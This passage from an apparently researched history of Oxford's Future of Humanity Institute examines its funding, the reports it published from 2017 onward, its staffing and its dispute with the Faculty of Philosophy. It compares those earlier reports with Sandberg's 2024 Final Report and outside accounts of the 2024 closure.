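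In the autumn FHI wrote that President Sauli Niinistö had told the UN General Assembly how important international work on biological risks was, "following FHI's advice on the subject area". This is more plausible than the claim in the Annual Review 2016 about a British commission on AI, because FHI had advised the Finnish government on this subject some months before. But "following" can mean either "after" or "because of", and FHI did not identify any passage or proposal in the speech that came from its advice. The record supports the claim that FHI contributed to Finnish thinking about pandemics, but not that it wrote the president's remarks.

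Dafoe and Miles Brundage wrote FHI's submission to the House of Lords committee on AI. On 11 September Brundage spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members of both houses that has no power to make policy. Both claims are easy to accept because FHI said only that it had given the evidence and the talk. But FHI also reported, in both the summer and the autumn, that Bostrom was advising "some key actors", without saying who they were or what he told them.

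A team that Dafoe was organising with Carrick Flynn did much of the AI strategy work. At the start of 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced that it had formed the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but would concentrate on more advanced future systems. Open Philanthropy later wrote that its 2017 grant had helped pay for part of the programme. FHI had told potential donors in the summer of 2017 that it wanted to do more in AI strategy, so in this case a stated plan can be matched to a grant and a new programme.

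### The gap after 2017

No quarterly update on 2018 or 2019 has been found. In FHI's news posts on AI, the next update after the one on the last quarter of 2017 covers January to March 2020, and the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists no report by FHI on itself for 2018 or 2019. FHI may have circulated something privately, but it probably stopped publishing the updates, which had already become less informative.

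| Period | Funding section | Work of each researcher |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2017 | Yes | Yes |
| April to June 2017 | Yes, with the same forecast | Yes |
| July to September 2017 | No | Yes |
| October to December 2017 | No | No |
| 2018 and 2019 | No update found | No update found |
| January to March 2020 | No | Only for research scholars |

The Future of Humanity Institute (2020) arranged its 2020 update by team. It wrote that the pandemic had disrupted the quarter, with everyone working from home, and that governments had asked its staff for advice "at the highest level" in Britain and the Czech Republic. It again published nothing about income, spending or reserves.

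### The awards of July 2018

The funding section disappeared shortly before FHI received by far the largest award in its history. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to FHI of up to £13,428,434 over three years, about eight times the general grant of the year before. If paid in full and in equal yearly amounts, the awards would have given FHI about £4.5 million a year, more than three times its expected spending for 2017.

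That total is a maximum, and Open Philanthropy revised it several times. An earlier version of the announcement is still on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

| | Version updated to September 2019 | Version updated to January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum award | £13,328,434 | £13,428,434 |
| Committed so far | $12,066,810 | $12,250,810 |

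The maximum is in pounds and the committed sum is in dollars, which makes the two look closer than they were. At $1.30 to the pound, the $12.25 million committed is about £9.4 million, or 70 per cent of the maximum. The rest depended on successful hiring. The committed sum rose by only $184,000 between the two versions.

Beckstead again investigated the award. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had listed questions to follow up, including what FHI's new staff had produced and whether the larger reserves had been useful. It answered neither of these in its short announcement of the new awards. The largest parts of the money were for a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt and for recruiting and keeping researchers in biosecurity and AI governance. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* also mentioned technical AI safety.

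FHI was preparing to grow before the award. Cotton-Barratt was planning researcher training in autumn 2017, and a job advertisement in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI March, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) described FHI as "entering a period of rapid expansion". In July 2019, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2019), FHI was recruiting at several levels of seniority in fields from AI safety to the philosophy of mind.

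### The Research Scholars Programme

Cotton-Barratt's training programme became the Research Scholars Programme, which FHI announced in June 2018. It gave people early in their careers time to work out which research would matter most for the long-term future. According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, FHI also offered up to eight full doctoral scholarships for students starting in 2019, with office space and a chance to join the Research Scholars Programme.

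The programme partly answered Open Philanthropy's worry about unsupervised junior staff by giving them an organised home, but it also brought in many more of them. The Future of Humanity Institute reported in *Next steps for departing research scholars* that ten scholars were leaving in autumn 2020 and that eight had plans they were willing to make public. Ashwin Acharya went to a Washington research centre on emerging technology, Carina Prunkl went to Oxford's new institute for AI ethics, and Cassidy Nelson stayed at FHI as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team. These are good posts for people trained in the subject, but FHI chose its scholars carefully, and some would have found similar posts without the programme. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded another £1,298,023 to hire future scholars.

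### Reports from the governance group

The governance group, by then called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published its own annual reports for 2018 and 2019. They are the closest thing to an FHI annual report for those years, but they leave out most of the institute's work on AI safety, biosecurity and macrostrategy.

GovAI (2018) counted more than ten research outputs. The best known was "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which 26 authors from FHI, Cambridge, the AI company OpenAI and elsewhere published in February 2018. It grew out of a workshop a year earlier, which FHI had described in its first update of 2017. The report looked about five years ahead and considered attacks on computer systems, physical attacks (such as those using drones) and political manipulation. It forecast that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, make some new ones possible, and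 make attacks more precise and harder to trace. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider possible misuse before publishing. FHI's records document the workshop, the draft and the published report, which is unusual for its policy work.

A year later, GovAI (2019) reported a core team of seven researchers, plus 16 affiliates and collaborators. It listed one major report, nine academic publications, four opinion articles and the group's first doctoral thesis. The major report was a survey of 2,000 Americans about AI and how to govern it. More than 250 people had applied for a new summer fellowship, which accepted five.

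Adding up the yearly totals would count some works more than once. GovAI named six works in its 2018 report, but "Policy Desiderata" had already appeared in FHI's Annual Review 2016, and the survey of AI researchers in the updates on 2017. Two more, on the balance between attack and defence and on Bostrom's "vulnerable world", appeared again in 2019, when journals published them, which leaves only two that belong to 2018 alone. Six of the nine academic publications for 2019 were papers for a conference in February 2020, and FHI listed five of them again in its update for that quarter. It is not improper to report a paper first as a draft and then as an article, but doing so makes output look larger to anyone who reads the reports in sequence.

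GovAI also wrote that Jeffrey Ding, its specialist on China, had testified with Helen Toner "to the US Congress". According to FHI's own news post, they testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress set up this influential commission to advise it, but the hearing was not before members of Congress.

### An outside reader's verdict

One reviewer outside FHI assessed the main AI safety organisations every December to help donors choose between them. The reviewer read many of their papers and tried to compare each group's output with its budget, a comparison FHI's own reports had made difficult since 2008.

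The verdict on the research was largely favourable. In 2018 the reviewer thought FHI had produced "a decent amount" and called two of Armstrong's papers excellent. In one of them, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed why a machine cannot work out what people want simply by watching them. They treated a person's behaviour as the result of her preferences, *R*, and her way of acting on them. An observer sees only the behaviour, and a perfectly rational person with preferences *R* acts exactly like a perfectly perverse one who has the opposite preferences, *−R*, and always chooses what she likes least. Assuming that the simplest explanation is true does not help, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A designer therefore has to build in some assumptions about how people think.

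The reviewer was less impressed by the policy work. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" seemed a good introduction for policymakers but hardly touched on existential risk, so its main value was to build credibility. The reviewer found little new in Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on technologies that could by default devastate civilisation. These judgements partly reflect the reviewer's doubt that politicians could do much for AI safety. In 2019 the reviewer called two more FHI papers "excellent", one on economic growth and existential risk and the other on limiting how hard a machine pursues an imperfect goal.

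FHI did badly on openness. It did not answer the reviewer's emails about donations in either year, while the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell shared detailed accounts and the Cambridge centre on existential risk gave rough figures. Neither review could give a figure for FHI's spending or reserves. In 2018 the reviewer's only source on the Open Philanthropy award to FHI was the funder's brief announcement. The review mistook pounds for dollars and gave the award as $13.4 million, about $4 million too low. Both reviews concluded that FHI seemed to be short of talented people more than of money, which weakened the case for donating.

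## The reports compared with the 2024 Final Report

Sandberg wrote FHI's Final Report with help from former colleagues, but the judgements in it are his own. He deposited it in Oxford's research archive on 12 April 2024, four days before FHI closed. The report is 92 pages long, and about a quarter of it is an appendix of photographs. He calls it an oral history by some of FHI's members and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

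Sandberg had worked at FHI almost from the start and saw most of what he describes, but he also consulted the old reports. He takes his figures for FHI's output between November 2005 and July 2007 from the 2007 Achievements Report: 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. Based on these figures, he calls the institute "very prolific", though he concedes that some of the work probably served to satisfy grants. The figures repeat FHI's own count from 17 years earlier, so they do not confirm it.

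By April 2024 FHI no longer had donors to persuade, and Sandberg could include a section called "Where we failed". It is about a page long, compared with more than thirty pages on research. He writes that FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the Faculty of Philosophy and several times misjudged how others in the university would receive its messages. He also thinks FHI did rather badly at managing its growth from a small, informal group into a larger organisation. Open Philanthropy had raised a related worry about the supervision of junior researchers in 2017.

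### Staff

Sandberg remembers only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years. The Achievements Report for 2008 to 2010 puts the research staff at two for half of that period, including Bostrom. Excluding him, as Sandberg does, would make it one. The accounts agree only for the time when FHI was at full strength, with Sandberg, Mandelbaum and Roache, who had returned from leave, all in post.

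Even three may be too low for some months, since the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four research fellows who had arrived by the end of 2006: Sandberg, Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel.

*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history by the journalist Tom Ough from November 2024, is a second source for the last years. Ough gives a comparison instead of a number.

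| Date | Headcount | Who is included | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | 3 | Salaried researchers, without the director | Sandberg |
| Half of 2008 to 2010 | 2 | Research staff, with the director | Achievements Report |
| End of 2016 | About 24 | Researchers, support staff and research associates | Annual Review 2016 |
| Just before the pandemic | About 40 | Staff, without interns, summer fellows and visitors | Sandberg |
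| June 2022 | Same as in 2017 | Not stated | Ough |

The increase from 24 to 40, or two-thirds in three years, is not a reliable measure of growth, because the 24 included research associates and Sandberg does not say whether his 40 did. If he left them out, the paid staff grew faster than that. If he counted the research scholars and doctoral students who came from 2018 onwards, much of the growth was in trainees.

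The later fall in staff numbers had more than one cause. FHI could not hire freely after 2020, and its governance group, by then its largest team, left in 2021 to set up on its own. FHI also relied on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 per cent of the people it hired were offered an extension. Without recruitment, staff numbers would therefore fall quickly even if nobody resigned.

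### Money from 2005 to 2016

A long footnote in the Final Report contains the only known funding totals that FHI published for its first decade. They are especially useful for 2011 to 2015, when FHI issued no proper report.

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006 to 2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, through its programme on future technology | 2012 to 2014 | £1.2 million |
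| Private donor, supplementing that programme | 2012 to 2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin | 2013 to 2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Total | | £4.385 million |

Sandberg writes that 60 per cent of the funding came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The amounts work out to 57, 21 and 22 per cent, or 62, 21 and 17 per cent if the £225,000 is counted with the programme it supplemented. His percentages are a fair rounding of either set.

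These figures do not cover all of FHI's income up to 2016. In the main text Sandberg also lists $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and €2 million from the European Research Council, together worth about £2.6 million at the time. Adding both in full would raise the total to roughly £7 million and cut the Martin School's share to 36 per cent. Some of this money was for Cambridge and much of it was for later years, so the true share lies between 36 per cent and the share without these grants. The figures also omit ENHANCE, an EU project on human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg calls it FHI's first major project but does not say how much FHI received for it.

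The founding grant of £1.3 million comes to £186,000 a year if spread evenly over seven years. Donors gave FHI £231,000 in 2008 to 2009, so the two sources together would have provided £417,000, with 55 per cent from donors. This is close to FHI's statement that the School and donors each provided about half of its budget, and it suggests that Althaus's estimate of £462,000 was slightly high.

The figure for private donors fits less well. Gifts in 2008 to 2009 amount to 30 per cent of the £760,000 that Sandberg reports for the period before 2016, or 24 per cent without the Bright Horizons Foundation, which was not an individual. If his total is complete, the other nine years averaged less than £60,000 each. The year 2008 to 2009 may have been exceptional, since one anonymous donor gave £161,000, or Sandberg's total may be incomplete.

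The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, a page on the School's website, gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding, two years before the last School money in Sandberg's list. The word "direct" probably explains the difference. The later £1.2 million went through a sister programme that Bostrom also directed, which Sandberg treats as part of FHI. Without that money, the School's contribution is almost halved.

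Amlin's money was tied to research on insurance models. Sandberg writes that this work was useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to another Oxford institute. A fifth of the funding in his breakdown therefore paid for work outside FHI's main interests, which supports Bostrom's earlier complaint about having to chase grants.

After the awards of 2018, FHI had the opposite problem. Sandberg values the awards at £13.3 million and says, without giving a figure, that a large part remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze it altogether. Open Philanthropy had committed only about 70 per cent of the maximum by January 2021, so some of the money probably never reached Oxford. The committed sum had hardly risen since September 2019, which the hiring freeze cannot fully explain because it began during 2020. Under "What we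 did well", Sandberg says that long-term, flexible funding is worth more than big funding, and FHI's experience with its largest grant supports this.

### Dating the turn to AI

In Sandberg's account, FHI turned to AI between 2009 and 2011. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. An early manuscript circulated at the January 2011 conference, which Sandberg describes as FHI's first to focus explicitly on AI. The institute then hired Armstrong and Dewey to work on technical safety.

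Someone who had only the reports of the time would have dated the change later than Sandberg does. The research and events known from the Achievements Report for 2008 to 2010 were on other subjects, mainly cognitive enhancement. The technical reports the institute issued next fit Sandberg's account better. They include a 2011 survey on machine intelligence and the 2013 paper "Racing to the Precipice", which models how competition to build AI first can push developers to neglect safety.

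In his pages on research, Sandberg writes that AI had been a major focus "since the earliest days", but in his history he says that it was not a core part of FHI's academic research until Bostrom's book. The surviving evidence supports the history. People at FHI worried about AI from the start but did not publish much on it for some years.

In an appendix, Sandberg reproduces eight versions of FHI's stated goals from its website, dated between October 2005 and 2020. None of them mentions AI or existential risk. In the first two, FHI promised to study how new technology might change the human condition, which suited its work on enhancement. In October 2008 it dropped the mention of technology and kept only the "big picture questions" that it had added a year earlier. Sandberg concludes that the goals stayed fairly clear throughout, but they were so broad that FHI could change its main subject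 without rewriting them.

Hindsight also makes the change look more deliberate. Sandberg presents it as FHI's usual method, which was to find a neglected subject, show that progress was possible, attract good people and move on once others had taken it up. He says enhancement had come to seem less urgent than AI and the debate about it had settled into fixed positions. Both reasons are plausible, but the EU money for enhancement had run out in 2008, and the Martin School's next large grant, secured in 2011, was for studying future technology. Sandberg mentions these facts without connecting them to the change of subject.

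He also simplifies some results. He writes that the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and her colleagues expected human-level AI within a few decades. That matches one of their answers but omits the much later date that other respondents gave for the automation of every occupation. Elsewhere in the report, he says more carefully that such surveys have mainly shown how little consensus there is.

### Claims of influence

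The Final Report omits the boldest claims in FHI's earlier reports. It does not mention the standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence that FHI thought the British government had promised, or the Finnish president's speech to the UN. It describes the Finnish work only as a workshop with the foreign ministry that led to a report. Sandberg may have doubted the earlier claims or lacked room for them.

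Most of what he does claim is easier to check. He lists eight people whom the British Parliament invited to speak. He also says that, after FHI's own reports stopped, the Paymaster General spoke favourably of *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience that FHI staff co-wrote, and the prime minister quoted Ord's book at the UN. Ough also reports the quotation and dates it to 2021. These examples show that ministers or their speechwriters had read FHI's work, but not that any policy changed because of it.

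The Final Report still overstates at least one claim. Sandberg writes that the UN invited Bostrom to address its 70th General Assembly, while Ough describes the October 2015 event as a briefing to a UN committee. FHI's governance group had similarly overstated its testimony by describing it as "to the US Congress".

In another case, Sandberg leaves out what may be the most serious of all the complaints about Oxford's administration. He writes in the Final Report that FHI researchers set up a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, which advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, told Ough that he had wanted to expand it to forecast later waves across the world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. Accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the team wanted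 to hire outside software engineers.

Outside opinions of the research are more mixed than Sandberg's. They appear in an extended version of Ough's article, which became a chapter of his book on preventing catastrophes. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough (*The Misfit Prodigy*, 2025) that much of the work was of low quality and perhaps harmful. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks without studying the institutions that produce them all. Seth Baum, who works at another catastrophic risk institute, thought FHI's picture of a single AI taking over the world had become dated, though it might yet prove right. He still gave Bostrom credit for backing up his fame with substantial research. No retrospective on this scale has turned up from 2026.

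### Trouble with the faculty before 2020

No report that FHI published between 2008 and 2019 is known to mention a dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy. This is weak evidence that relations were good. Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, and by then FHI had stopped publishing regular updates.

There are also signs of irritation in a poem Bostrom wrote in 2018, which Sandberg prints, about Oxford's "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules". The poem is affectionate on the whole, since Bostrom also writes that such an inefficient university has hiding places where an odd institute can grow.

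By 2019 the mood was more anxious. According to Ough, FHI's staff compiled a shared document that year on what might destroy the institute, and many of them suggested some form of "administrative headwinds", a phrase that also appears in FHI's closing statement of 2024. The former member who described the document to Ough also recalled that people had mentioned the hiring freeze, but every account dates the freeze to 2020. He may have misremembered the year, or there may have been an earlier and milder restriction. Sandberg writes of "hiring freezes" in the plural, which would fit an earlier one.

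Another suggestion in the document, which was not made public, was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private files, where it had little effect on anyone else. Ten people endorsed it, compared with 15 for the most popular suggestion.

### The freeze and the closure

Sandberg describes the end of FHI as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, and senior and junior researchers left over the next few years. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

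Ough dates the freeze to late 2020 and says the university sometimes negotiated exceptions to it. The freeze covered new research scholars, for whom Open Philanthropy had awarded almost £1.3 million in May 2020.

The university has said very little. It told Ough in a statement that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. It recognised the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. An academic philosophy blog received a similar statement, which a contributor to *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on LessWrong, called a "non-statement". Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

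The best case for the faculty comes from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail when they should have used the university's system, and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These are petty matters. More seriously, FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and its staff said Oxford did not take this well.

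Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which Ough has read, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought it was well meant and said it set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg discusses many of the same problems with delegation and university politics in "Where we failed", but he does not criticise Bostrom by name.

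The Faculty of Philosophy seems to have objected to FHI as an organisation more than to its subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and shared many of FHI's interests, was still open when Ough wrote. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford also announced a new laboratory in the faculty, on AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that it was meant as a replacement, but his only evidence is the timing and wording of the announcement.

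His histories are the fullest accounts by an outsider, but they rely mostly on FHI's side. He interviewed many former staff, while the faculty chair declined to speak and the university sent only its statement. FHI's memorial page links to both versions.

#### Bostrom's old email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In the email he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur while describing how others would hear such a claim. He released the email himself because he had learned that Émile Torres, a critic of FHI's ideas, was about to. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

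Some newspapers made this a large part of the story. The student paper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* took the quotation in its headline from Torres and recalled both the email and the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent backer of effective altruism. Cherwell also reported that Elon Musk gave £1 million in 2015 for research on AI. This is probably the Future of Life Institute's $1.5 million grant for Bostrom's centre, which was worth a little under £1 million and came from a fund Musk had contributed to. The Oxford Times mentioned Musk in its first sentence but otherwise closely followed FHI's own explanation.

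The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* goes further and says that the controversy led to the closure. The controversy is unlikely to fully explain the closure, because the freeze began more than two years before the email came to light. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had influenced its decision and was told it had not. The email may still have lost FHI allies when it needed them, and some of FHI's own staff disliked the apology. Sandberg mentions neither the email nor the suspension, although FHI's director had been cut off from his staff for part of its last full year.
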